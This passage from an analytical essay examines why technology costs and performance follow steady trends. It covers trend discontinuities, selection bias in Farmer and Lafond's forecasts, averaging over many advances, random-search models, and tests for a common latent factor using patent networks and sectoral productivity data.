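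Even when the data are settled, the number of jumps depends on the trend line fitted to them. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress when it fitted one straight line to the whole history, but it found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it fitted separate lines to different periods. For example, the step from 413 to 434 mph equals less than four years of progress at the average rate between 1898 and 1963, about 5.7 mph a year, but almost twelve years at the 1.8 mph a year that AI Impacts measured just before the jet cars took over.

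The effect is even larger for ships. AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it measured them against straight lines and exponentials, but none when it used a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The SS Great Eastern, a huge civilian ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Ships can't become infinitely large, so the hyperbola may be useless for forecasting even though it removes the jumps.

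A reader of Sempere's post objected that almost any development can look continuous with enough hindsight and variables. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether a development surprised decision-makers. Sempere replied that he hadn't explained jumps away like this, and that he had counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers built several successive versions during the Second World War.

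### Jumps that change the slope

Some advances also change how fast a technology improves afterwards. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the highest known temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year after 1911. A new family of ceramics then raised it to 35 kelvin in 1986 and 93 kelvin in 1987. The second step equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts fitted a separate line to the records from 1986 onwards and found a rate of 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

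The faster rate didn't last, at least for materials at ordinary pressure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record stayed at about 133 kelvin for more than 30 years before researchers raised it to about 150. At 5.7 kelvin a year, the record would have passed 300 kelvin in that time, which is warmer than most rooms. The gain averages about half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986, and it came in one step. Some other materials superconduct near room temperature under extreme pressure, so whether progress stalled depends on whether those materials are included.

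AI Impacts found changes of slope elsewhere too. The airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke it in 1956, and by 129 mph a year afterwards. Soon after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. A forecaster who treated these events as isolated jumps and expected the old rate to return at once would have underestimated later progress. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of expecting the new rate to last, as superconductors show.

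### What charts and yearly averages hide

A logarithmic chart can make a bad year look trivial, but it doesn't affect volatility or forecast errors, which researchers calculate from the numbers.

Averaging, by contrast, changes the numbers. Many of the costs in Farmer and Lafond's data are yearly averages, which hide sudden changes within the year. If a cost follows a random walk, averaging makes its measured volatility about 18% too low. It also makes each year's change look more like the next, because a shock in the middle of one year affects part of that year's average and all of the next year's. Averaging alone would make about 27% of each year's shock seem to recur the following year. That is close to Farmer and Lafond's direct estimates from the individual series, so much of the carry-over in those estimates may come from averaging. Averaging would not explain the much larger carry-over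 implied by their forecast errors.

Sparse records can make sudden progress even harder to see. AI Impacts' data on book production have one point every 50 or 100 years, so a jump would look the same as a decade of rapid growth.

### Whether successful forecasts answer the objection

Selection alone can't explain why forecasts succeed. Anyone who searches enough old data will find some straight lines that arose by chance, but there is no reason to expect those lines to continue. If forecasts made only with the data available at the time beat a forecast of no change, the trends must persist to some degree.

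Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts only partly meet this standard. Each forecast used only earlier costs, but they chose the technologies using the whole record, including the years being forecast. Someone in 1960 couldn't have known which technologies would be selected. Technologies that improved for a while and then stalled would have led to bad forecasts, and this way of selecting tends to exclude them.

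As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time on a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. But they drew every half from the 53 that had passed. The check shows that no small group of those technologies produced the result, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold with the other 13 included, or with technologies that never reached the database.

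The selected sample is a bigger problem for the claim that a technology picked at random will keep getting cheaper than for the random walk model's estimates of uncertainty. The model allows costs to rise, fall or stay level, and the researchers judged each technology's errors against its own volatility, so the model's estimates might work for crude oil as well as for milk.

A better test would start from a list made before anyone knew how the technologies would turn out. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a blog post about improvement rates estimated from patents, suggests picking technology fields at random and studying their productivity in detail. Patents are a useful starting point because inventors also patent things that fail. Researchers could draw 100 fields at random from the 1,757 with patent-based estimates and choose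 a measure for each before looking at its history, preferably the cost of what its users want from it. They would then publish ten-year forecasts with 95% ranges and follow every field for the full ten years, counting any that disappeared as results rather than missing data.

If the ranges were right, about 95 of the 100 outcomes should fall inside them. If the fields' errors were also independent, fewer than 90 would fall inside only about 1% of the time, so a result that low would strongly suggest that the selected samples had made technology look too predictable. Researchers who didn't want to wait ten years could take an old trade catalogue, forecast the price of every item using only earlier data, and trace what happened to each one, including any that manufacturers withdrew.

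## How many small advances can add up to a steady trend

If a technology's past costs help to forecast its later ones, something must keep its costs falling at a similar rate over time. One version of the common-form explanation is that each technology improves through so many separate advances that good and bad luck largely cancel out. How fully they cancel depends on how many advances there are, how unequal they are and whether they arrive independently.

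### Why advances multiply

The cost of sequencing DNA depends on several quantities that multiply together, including how many times a machine has to read each stretch of DNA, how long a reading takes and how much DNA it needs. The LessWrong user VipulNaik (2014), in *Stories for exponential growth*, quotes this example from a reader, Ben Kuhn. If cost is the product p × q × r × s, then a 5% cut to any one of the four cuts the whole cost by 5%. On a logarithmic scale the gains simply add:

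log(cost) = log(p) + log(q) + log(r) + log(s)

About 14 cuts of 5% halve the cost, in whatever order they come.

When costs add together, an improvement to one part has a smaller effect on the total. If a product has four parts that cost $25 each, a 5% cut to one part takes only 1.25% off the total. Further work on the same part achieves less and less, because the other $75 remains.

VipulNaik thought that multiplying successive gains could explain roughly exponential progress but not a precise exponential, since nothing guarantees the same percentage gain every year. If engineers can make a cut of p this year and another of q next year, more money might let them make both at once. VipulNaik also suggested, with little confidence, that industry roadmaps might even out the pace. Chip manufacturers plan their factories around expected progress, so a research company gains little by getting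 ahead of the plan.

### The averaging calculation

Suppose advances arrive at random, n a year on average, and each adds the same amount s to the logarithm of performance. Average yearly progress is n × s. The number of advances in a year has a standard deviation of √n, so yearly progress has a standard deviation of s × √n. Dividing this by the average gives the relative variation:

variation = 1/√n

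A technology that improves by 10% in an average year would usually improve by between 9% and 11% if it had 100 advances a year, because the variation would be 10% of the average. With four advances a year, the variation would be 50% of the average, and the usual range would be 5% to 15%.

Real advances differ in size. Let c be the coefficient of variation of their sizes, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The formula becomes

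variation = √(1 + c²)/√n

| Advances per year (n) | Inequality of sizes (c) | Variation in yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (all equal) | 50% |
| 100 | 0 (all equal) | 10% |
| 100 | 2 | 22% |
| 100 | 5 | 51% |
| 2,600 | 5 | 10% |

With c = 5, a hundred advances produce about as much variation as four equal ones. For example, c is 5 if one advance in 26 produces all the improvement. Only about four in a hundred advances would then matter, and a given year could bring two or six of them by chance.

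Inventions seem to be very unequal, at least in the money they earn. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even a large portfolio of projects leaves substantial variability in returns.

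The number of advances needed also depends on the shape of the distribution. In *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996), data on university patents, drugs and technology start-ups were closer to a log-normal distribution than to a Pareto distribution, which has more extreme winners. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the profits follow a bell curve. If Scherer and Harhoff's returns were log-normal, c would be about 1.9 in their least unequal data and about 45 in their most unequal. Keeping yearly variation to 10% would then take about 460 advances a year in the first case and about 200,000 in the second. However, a slightly better product can win a whole market, so profits may well be more unequal than the technical gains behind them.

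The square-root rule fails altogether if the tail is fat enough. In economics, *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that shocks to individual firms don't average out across an economy if a few firms are large enough. Shocks to the 100 largest American firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in the growth of national output. If firm sizes follow Zipf's law, the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. According to *Lecture 5*, a set of Oxford notes that covers Gabaix's argument, fluctuations then shrink in proportion to 1/ln(N), where N is the number of firms, instead of 1/√N. Going from 100 firms to 10,000 would only halve the fluctuations, whereas with firms of equal size it would cut them tenfold.

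### What the cost data imply

The cost data allow a rough check. In the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted, volatility rises by 0.76 for each unit of drift. If all of that volatility came from the random arrival of equal advances, 1/√n would be 0.76, so n would be about 1.7 advances a year. The same calculation for individual technologies, using their estimates, gives the following:

| Technology | Volatility divided by drift | Equal advances per year that would match |
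|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.48 | 4.3 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Solar modules | 1.50 | 0.4 |

These figures are illustrative and don't count actual inventions. Chips probably don't get cheaper through four equal advances a year. If the advances were very unequal, the count would be higher, since 45 advances a year with c = 5 would match the data as well as 1.7 equal ones. Advances may also arrive together, for example when a new factory puts many into use at once.

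Much of the volatility probably comes from sources other than advances, such as changes in raw material prices, demand and profit margins. Advances can only lower costs, so if they were the only source of variation, costs would never rise. Yet solar modules often become more expensive. This noise inflates the volatility and makes n look too small, so 1.7 is a lower bound if we consider only this noise. But averaging costs within each year makes n look too large, and correcting for that could lower the estimate to about 1.2.

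The cost data therefore give little support to the idea that hundreds of similar, independent advances smooth out each year's progress. But a trend can look steady over decades with far fewer. At 1.7 equal advances a year, a decade brings about 17, and the variation in total progress falls to 24%. Over 34 years it falls to 13%. This calculation assumes that the average number and size of advances stay the same, but doesn't explain why they would.

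### A model of random search

Models that treat invention as a random search suggest how the average size and frequency of advances might change over time. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) proposed that firms search at random within a fixed population of technological possibilities and keep the best one they find.

Suppose that each attempt produces a new design with a cost anywhere between 0 and 1, all equally likely. If the current cost is c, the chance that the new design is cheaper is also c. A success cuts the cost by half on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2. As the cost falls, successes bring the same percentage gain but become rarer. The exact result is that after t attempts the average cost is

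cost = 1/(1 + t)

The average cost falls to a tenth of the maximum after 9 attempts and to a hundredth after 99. This relationship is a power law, like Wright's law, but with attempts in place of cumulative production. Muth's theory also fits the slow start of many cost curves, the irregularity of improvements and the eventual end of cost reduction.

Real products have parts that affect one another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a network of components, each with its own cost. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room with a forklift, which a conveyor belt might later replace. In the simplest version, changing any component affects d components, namely itself and d − 1 others. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

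1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw new random costs for all of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

The more components an attempt affects, the harder it is to improve them all together. The table shows an attempt's chance of success once every component's cost has fallen to a tenth of its maximum, again assuming all costs are equally likely.

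| Components affected by each change (d) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 29% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 21% |
| 4 | 1 in 938 | 16% |

In the long run, the model's cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

The constant γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in the table. With γd = 3, cost falls by about 20% per doubling, which is typical of published experience curves. The total number of components affects how long the slow start lasts, but not the exponent.

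Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the link between d and the speed of improvement in 27 fields. They read 60 patents to find words, such as "undesirable" and "prevent", that tend to appear when one part of a design interferes with another. They narrowed 30 candidates to six and counted these in each field's patents. Fields with fewer such words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the differences in speed. The word count is a crude measure of d, which may have weakened the correlation. The test also didn't cover the model's predictions about steadiness.

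### Bottlenecks and staircases

Those predictions depend on how costs fall when some components have more connections than others. A component's cost can change when engineers redesign it or any component that affects it. How fast its cost falls depends largely on the easiest of these redesigns, which is the one that affects the fewest components. For some components, even the easiest redesign affects many others. The component for which that number is highest eventually makes up most of the total cost and slows the improvement of the whole technology.

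McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven components, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four components tied as the slowest to improve. Random variations in their progress partly cancelled out, so the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, the slowest component could improve only through redesigns that affected at least four components, while the next slowest needed redesigns that affected only two. The slowest component's cost barely moved for long periods and then dropped sharply on the rare occasions when an attempt succeeded, so the total cost fell in uneven steps.

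This weakens Greenblatt's suggestion that technologies with many parts should improve steadily. An aircraft with thousands of parts could still improve in jumps if one of them, such as the engine, accounted for most of the remaining difficulty. In the model, steadiness depends on how many components are tied as the worst bottleneck.

The model is also deliberately simple. Its inventors try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and the connections between components never change. McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do better than random search, and that engineers often improve a technology by changing those connections.

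More importantly, the power law relates cost to attempts, not to years. If engineers made the same number of attempts each year and γd were 3, cost would fall by 21% between the first year and the second, but by only 3% between the tenth and the eleventh. To keep cost falling by 10% every year, the cumulative number of attempts would have to grow by about 37% a year. Under random search, improvement therefore slows unless effort grows or new possibilities appear. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, obtained exponential improvement over time by adding a growing stock of ideas that inventors in all fields draw on and combine. This stock is a driver shared across technologies, which the random-search explanation had seemed not to need.

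### Advances that come in bursts

The averaging calculation also assumes that one advance doesn't make the next more likely. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, from superconducting materials and AI benchmarks to Formula 1 racing. However, attempts that beat the previous best came in bursts with long gaps between them, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be.

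If records arrived independently, the variance in their number would be no larger than the mean, so a task expected to produce 100 records would usually produce between 90 and 110. In Yin and Wang's data, the variance grew roughly as the square of the mean, so the variation relative to the mean did not shrink as records accumulated.

This is a serious problem for simple averaging within a single task, but less so for a whole technology, where a burst in one part can coincide with a lull in another. Some of the extra variance may also reflect lasting differences between tasks, since easy tasks would produce more records than hard ones even if each task's records arrived independently. Yin and Wang also counted attempts rather than years, and weighted tiny and huge improvements equally.

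M'Hamdi and Jeong found weaker signs of clustering when they measured, in years, the gaps between advances in electronic components. They compared the real dates with dates shuffled within eight-year blocks, to allow for slow changes in the underlying rate. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, they found no clear difference, though they had only 109 complete gaps to study. In their wider set of 204 capabilities, a given capability advanced substantially in about one year in nine. A product that depended on 16 such capabilities, all advancing independently, would therefore average nearly two substantial advances a year, even though each capability went without one in most years.

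### If a few major ideas drive progress

If a field depended on a few major ideas, averaging over small advances would do little to explain its steady progress. Greenblatt's puzzle about machine learning began from this possibility. The usual reply is that a major idea is seldom finished when it first appears. Its first version is often worse than the established technology, and many people have to work out the details before it catches up. Early cars and digital computers needed years of such work.

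Suppose an established technology improves by 5% a year, and a new one starts with a quarter of its performance but improves by 30% a year. The new technology takes the lead after about six and a half years. At that point, the best available performance starts growing by 30% a year instead of 5%, but it doesn't jump. Anyone who followed the new technology from the start would have had several years' warning. If the new technology had started with twice the performance of the old one, the best available performance would have jumped immediately, by as much as the old technology improves in about 14 years.

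Small improvements play a similar role in Yin and Wang's model. Each attempt either replaces every component at once or refines one component of the best solution so far. Refinements produce most of the records, because after each success the search moves to another component with room to improve. Results from programming contests fit this account. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solution, and so refine it, as when it was hidden.

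Some major ideas do cause jumps. The ceramic superconductors of the 1980s raised both the level and the slope of the trend. An idea is more likely to cause a jump if it needs little work to become useful, as is often the case in software, or if few people are working in the field. A company that develops an idea in secret can also create a jump for outsiders while its own engineers see gradual progress. Even when a major idea causes no jump, it can make a forecast wrong if the forecast was made before anyone had thought of the idea. It is unclear how often such ideas change the slope, because some may only keep an existing trend going as older methods reach their limits.

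*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) described how sudden discoveries could lead to gradual improvement. In their model, applied research is a search among possibilities opened up by basic research, and it is more productive when the technology in use is further behind basic knowledge. A scientific breakthrough widens this gap, so technology improves faster at first, then slows again as applied researchers catch up. If effort on both kinds of research stays constant, technology eventually improves as fast as basic knowledge grows, and the amount of applied research affects only how far behind it stays.

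## What a common latent factor is and how to test for one

In Evenson and Kislev's model, a technology eventually improves only as fast as basic knowledge grows. If the makers of solar panels, plastics and computer chips all drew on the same body of knowledge, its growth would be a common latent factor. It would affect the pace of improvement in all three industries but wouldn't appear in any record of their costs. Statisticians can look for such a factor without knowing what it is, by checking whether many technologies improve more or less than usual in the same years.

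### The factor model

The simplest model divides a technology's improvement in a given year into its own average, the effect of the shared factor and its own noise:

improvement(i, t) = a(i) + b(i) × F(t) + e(i, t)

Here i is the technology, t is the year and improvement is the fall in the logarithm of cost. a(i) is the technology's average improvement, F(t) is the shared factor, b(i) is the technology's sensitivity to that factor, and e(i, t) is the noise.

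Technologies can share a factor and still improve at very different rates. Suppose solar panels' own average is 0.08 and their sensitivity to the factor is 1, while chips' own average is 0.40 and their sensitivity is 2. In a year when the factor is 0.02, panels improve by 0.10 and chips by 0.44, apart from noise. In a year when the factor is −0.01, they improve by 0.07 and 0.38.

Now suppose the factor is 0.02 every year. Apart from noise, panels then improve by 0.10 every year and chips by 0.44. But the data would look the same if there were no factor and the two technologies' own averages were 0.10 and 0.44. A constant factor only adds to each average, so no amount of cost data could reveal it. Co-movement is therefore evidence of a shared driver, because it comes from the part of the factor that varies, but a chart full of steady slopes is not.

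A latent factor is hard to test as an explanation for steady progress because it can make progress steady only to the extent that it is constant, while we can detect it only to the extent that it varies, which makes progress less steady. Co-movement would show that technologies share an influence, but not that this influence is why they progress steadily, and a constant driver could exist even if researchers found no co-movement. To detect a constant driver, they would need a time or place in which something changed it, as the Second World War changed the pace of military production.

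The steadiness of the driver would also need explaining. Worldwide research spending, for example, might grow evenly because thousands of organisations set their budgets separately and their ups and downs largely cancel out. Averaging would then still be the underlying reason for the steadiness, but it would be averaging over budgets instead of inventions.

### An example with 53 technologies

Suppose 53 technologies, the number in Farmer and Lafond's forecasting tests, each have their own noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 a year. They are all equally sensitive to a shared factor with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between any two of them is the factor's share of the total variance:

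0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2

A correlation of 0.2 is easy to miss. With 15 years of data on two unrelated technologies, a correlation of at least 0.25, positive or negative, would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Detecting the factor with any confidence from a single pair would take about a century of data.

The factor is much easier to see in the average of all 53 technologies. Their separate noises mostly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of 0.10/√53 = 0.014, but the factor doesn't cancel because it moves every technology in the same direction. The yearly average therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.014²) = 0.052.

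| Standard deviation or correlation of yearly improvement | Without the factor | With the factor |
|---|---|---|
| One technology (standard deviation) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Two technologies (correlation) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Difference between two technologies (standard deviation) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Average of all 53 (standard deviation) | 0.014 | 0.052 |

The factor accounts for 20% of the variance in any one technology but 93% of the variance in the average of all 53. If analysts knew the size of each technology's own noise, they could detect the factor about 95% of the time with five years of data on all 53.

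The table also shows that a common factor can safely be ignored when estimating the difference between two equally sensitive technologies, because it moves both by the same amount. Farmer and Lafond made such a comparison when they estimated how soon solar modules might undercut a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no tendency to get cheaper. They found that the two were equally likely to be the cheaper after about 11 years. They assumed that the shocks to the two technologies were independent. If the shocks had a correlation of 0.2 and the technologies were equally volatile, the uncertainty about the gap between them would be only about 11% smaller.

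The common factor matters much more to someone who invests in many technologies. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) applies portfolio theory to technologies whose costs fall with experience. It assumes for simplicity that shocks to different technologies are uncorrelated, but notes that correlated shocks could be important over several periods. An investor who spread money evenly over the 53 technologies in the example and assumed uncorrelated shocks would underestimate the yearly risk by a factor of about 3.4.

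A simple average can miss a factor that helps some technologies and harms others, because the two effects would cancel. Factor analysis avoids this by using the correlations among all the technologies to estimate how sensitive each one is to the factor.

Farmer and Lafond's data are poorly suited to either method because the series start and stop at different times. Most of the chemical records end by the early 1970s, and the record for DNA sequencing begins in 2001, so these records don't overlap. Farmer and Lafond also simulated each technology's shocks separately when they tested their model. If a factor did link the technologies, the hindcasts would contain less independent evidence than the simulations did.

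### Other causes of co-movement

Costs can move together even when technologies share no underlying driver. For example, suppose researchers adjust many cost series for inflation with the same price index. If the index understates inflation by one percentage point in a particular year, every technology will appear to have improved by one point less that year than it really did.

This matters more when the technologies are less noisy. If the index's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, or one percentage point, they create a correlation of only 0.01 between technologies whose own noise is 0.10. Between technologies as steady as milk, whose noise is 0.02, the same errors create a correlation of 0.2, as large as the one in the example.

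Oil prices are probably a bigger problem, because so many of the 53 technologies are chemicals. When oil becomes more expensive, many of their costs can rise together even if engineers learn as much as in any other year. Recessions can also make many series move together by cutting demand and profit margins across industries. Series from one source may also share errors. For example, the book behind the chemical data could have used the same method to fill gaps or choose price quotations for many products.

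Researchers could use the prices of things that barely improve, such as minerals, as a control. Farmer and Lafond mention work showing that the inflation-adjusted prices of more than a hundred minerals all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. If technology costs rose and fell along with mineral prices, the shared influence would more likely be energy, demand or the inflation adjustment than technical progress. If technology costs still moved together after researchers removed this influence, that would be better evidence for a common factor in technology.

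### Patents in about 650 fields

Patent records are longer and more complete than cost records. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, divided nearly ten million US patents from 1836 to 2017 into about 650 fields. They asked whether patenting grows faster in a field when it is growing faster in the fields its patents cite.

For each year from 1947, they calculated the share of a domain's citations that went to each other domain. They used these shares to weight the average growth of the cited domains, then compared that average with the domain's own growth over the same period. The two were positively correlated over one, five and ten years, and the correlation tended to be higher over longer periods. It also strengthened over the decades.

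As a control, the researchers kept each domain's citation shares but reassigned them to other domains at random. They did this 1,000 times, and the average correlation was close to zero. The result therefore depends on which domains cite which.

Neither this result nor the control is evidence for or against a common latent factor, because both compare domains with one another within the same period. A factor that added two percentage points to growth in every domain would also add two points to the average growth of the domains each one cites, so the correlation wouldn't change in either the real network or the random one.

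A factor that affected some domains more than others could produce the result. Suppose cheap computing helps electronics and software a great deal but furniture very little. Electronics and software patents also cite each other often. Electronics and software would then each grow at a similar rate to the domains they cite, even if citations carried no influence. Randomising the citations would remove this pattern whether or not the influence was real.

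Pichler and colleagues explain the pattern with links instead. In their model, each domain's long-run growth depends on its own research effort and on growth in the domains that supply its knowledge:

growth of domain i = own part(i) + β × weighted average growth of the domains it cites, including itself

They illustrate it with two technologies whose research efforts grow by 2% and 5% a year. Without links, knowledge in the two grows at those same rates. If each draws half its knowledge from the other, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%. If research effort in the slower technology then grows by 4% a year instead of 2%, its knowledge growth rises to 4.25%. The other technology's rises to 4.75%, even though its research effort still grows by 5% a year. The two technologies affect each other's growth rates without an outside driver.

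In the patent data, the researchers estimated β at 0.85 for one-year growth and 0.94 for ten-year growth. These values are very high, since at 1 or above growth would feed on itself without limit. But their main model gives each domain its own average and has no term for years that are good or bad across all domains. If the patent office cleared a backlog, patents would rise in nearly every domain, and the model could only attribute this to domains increasing one another's growth. Some of the apparent strength of the links between domains may come from such shared changes.

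### Forecasts from the patent network

Pichler and colleagues fitted their network model to data up to 2002 and forecast how many patents each domain would produce in each year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these forecasts with those from standard models that treated each domain separately. They measured the gain from using the network as the difference between the two percentage errors. If the separate model had an error of 70% and the network model had an error of 50%, the gain would be 20 percentage points.

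| | Uses the cited domains' actual future growth | Uses only data up to 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28% | 20% |
| Domains where the network model did better on average | 86% | 63% |
| Domains where it did significantly worse | 6% | 18% |

The 28% gain shows how much a domain's growth has in common with that of the domains it cites. It isn't a forecasting result in the usual sense, because nobody in 2002 knew how fast the cited domains would grow. A shared factor could produce the same gain, since a bad year in neighbouring domains would also indicate that the factor was low. The gain was about 3% for the first year and peaked at about 63% in 2009.

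The 20% gain is more impressive as a forecast because the model uses no information about future years, but it is weak evidence of co-movement. The model forecasts each domain's growth by combining the domain's own past record with those of domains up to three citation steps away. Growth records are noisy, and combining records from similar domains tends to give a better estimate of each domain's growth. This could improve forecasts even if the domains didn't influence one another.

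### Removing shared year effects

In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) removed shared year effects from their study of 6.5 million US patents in 128 sectors from 1976 to 2021. They measured links between sectors by citations and by how similar the wording of patent abstracts was. They subtracted each year's average across all sectors, which removes any influence that is equally strong in every sector. In one check, they also allowed for shared factors that affect some sectors more than others.

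The table shows how much a sector's patenting rose when patenting in linked sectors rose by 1%. Patents count for more if later patents cited them more often.

| Shared influences removed | Sectors linked by citations | Sectors linked by wording |
|---|---|---|
| Those equally strong in every sector | 0.107% | 0.541% |
| Those of different strength in different sectors | 0.026% | 0.218% |

Allowing for factors of varying strength cut the apparent effect of the links by about three-quarters for citations and 60% for wording, but both effects remained statistically significant. This suggests that patenting has both shared factors and links between sectors, and that an analysis without the factors would overstate the effect of the links. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake shared influences for knowledge passing between sectors.

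The method can also overstate the role of shared factors, because it represents them by yearly averages across all sectors. If an invention in one sector eventually helped nearly all the others, the method would count some of that effect as a shared factor. The drop of 60% to 75% therefore isn't a clean measure of how much a common driver matters.

Patent counts are also only indirect evidence about costs. They miss inventions that companies keep secret or never patent, and a simple count gives a trivial patent the same weight as a major one. US courts gradually allowed patents on software, business methods and genetically engineered bacteria, which could make patenting grow in several fields at once even if the pace of invention stayed the same. Many patents also belong to more than one domain, so one invention can raise several counts. To check whether this overlap explained their results,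 Pichler and colleagues used an older classification that gives each patent a single main class, and still found strong correlations. But they fixed the list of domains in advance, which leaves out the emergence of new fields, and they say that how patenting translates into lower costs still needs study.

### How links can imitate a common factor

Suppose technologies B and C both use technology A, and half of any shock to A passes to each of them. A's shocks and the separate noise in B and C all have a variance of 1. The correlation between B and C is then 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, the same as in the example with 53 technologies. An analyst with data only on B and C couldn't tell whether the correlation came from an outside driver or a shared supplier. Distinguishing the two is even harder with many technologies and indirect links.

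*Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks* (Foerster, Sarte and Watson, 2008) analysed the quarterly growth of 117 US industrial sectors from 1972 to 2007. If the sectors had moved independently, the growth of total industrial output would have had a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points at an annual rate. The actual figure was 5.8, because many sectors rose and fell together.

The size of the largest sectors could not be the main reason for this, even though the 20 largest made up more than half of output. Giving every sector the same weight made total output slightly more volatile, whereas it would have become less volatile if a few dominant sectors were the main cause, as Gabaix's argument about large firms would suggest.

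They then fitted a model with two shared factors, which accounted for 19% of the variation in the median sector and 87% of the variation in total output from 1984 to 2007. These figures are close to the 20% and 93% in the example, and show how an influence that is weak in most individual series can dominate the average.

The two factors might have come from links between sectors, since a shock to steel production also affects the makers of cars and machinery. To allow for this, Foerster and colleagues built a model of the economy in which sectors buy materials and capital goods from one another, based on official tables of these purchases. They worked backwards from each sector's growth to the shocks that must have caused it, then applied factor analysis to the shocks.

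| | 1972–1983 | 1984–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two sectors | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Variation in total output due to shared factors, before allowing for links | About 90% | 87% |
| Variation in total output due to shared factors, after allowing for links | 81% | 50% |

Links accounted for much of what had looked like a common factor in the later period, but little of it in the earlier one. In a simulated economy with links but no shared shocks, the average correlation for 1972–1983 was only 0.05, compared with 0.27 in the data. The split between links and shared factors also depends on the model of the economy. In an older model where materials take one period to arrive and there are no capital goods, links spread shocks less, so more of the variation is attributed to the shared factors.

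These results concern output, which rises and falls with the business cycle, so they aren't evidence about technological progress. But they do show that anyone who found a common factor in technology costs would have to allow for links before calling it a shared driver. They also show that a factor's strength can change. Data from only the years after 1984 would show much weaker co-movement between sectors than data from only the years before.

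### Shared trends in productivity

Nobody appears to have published a direct factor analysis of technology costs or performance. The closest study is probably *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022), which examines total factor productivity in 16 broad sectors of the US economy from 1950 to 2018. Total factor productivity is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It rises when technology improves, but it also depends on other things, such as how well firms organise their work.

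They removed short-lived ups and downs from each sector's growth rate and looked at the slow changes that remained. This suits the question about technology because a driver that changed over decades would barely show up in a comparison of single years. They then estimated how much of the slow change the sectors had in common.

In durable goods, which include computers and machinery, the shared part accounted for only 3% of the variation in the trends of labour and productivity growth. For the economy as a whole, it accounted for about a third of the variation in the trend of productivity growth. The share can be larger for the whole economy because averaging across sectors reduces the variation specific to each one. If 16 equally large sectors each had a shared part of 3%, the shared part would make up 33% of the variation in their average.

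The researchers also estimated that developments in particular sectors caused about three-quarters of the long-run changes in US economic growth. Construction alone reduced annual growth by roughly one percentage point between 1950 and 1980, and durable goods reduced it by almost two points between 2000 and 2018.

This is evidence against a strong shared driver whose pace changed over those decades, at least in the United States, but it doesn't rule out one with a constant pace. Broad sectors can also hide what happens to individual technologies. Durable goods, for example, include computers, which improve quickly, as well as furniture, which improves slowly.

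### Whether costs return to their trend

A single technology's record can also provide some evidence about what drives its progress. Suppose a product's cost normally falls by 10% a year and should be $100 this year, but a shortage raises it to $120. If a steady driver determines how low the cost can go, the cost should return to its old trend once the shortage ends, which would put it at $90 next year. But if progress is the sum of independent steps and the shock is a lasting one, the cost should fall by the usual 10% from $120, to $108 next year, and stay 20% above the old trend.

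Evenson and Kislev's model predicts catching up, because applied research becomes more productive when technology falls further behind basic knowledge, while a random walk with drift predicts no catching up. The models also differ in how accurate long-range forecasts should be. If costs return to a known trend, a forecast for twenty years ahead should be about as accurate as one for next year. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so forecast errors keep growing the further ahead we look.

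Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk mainly because it forecast better on average, especially over short periods. In an earlier study of similar data, Nagy and colleagues had assumed that costs return to a trend line. Farmer and Lafond say the earlier study's short-term forecasts were less accurate, and that Nagy and colleagues needed special assumptions to combine errors from forecasts of different lengths.

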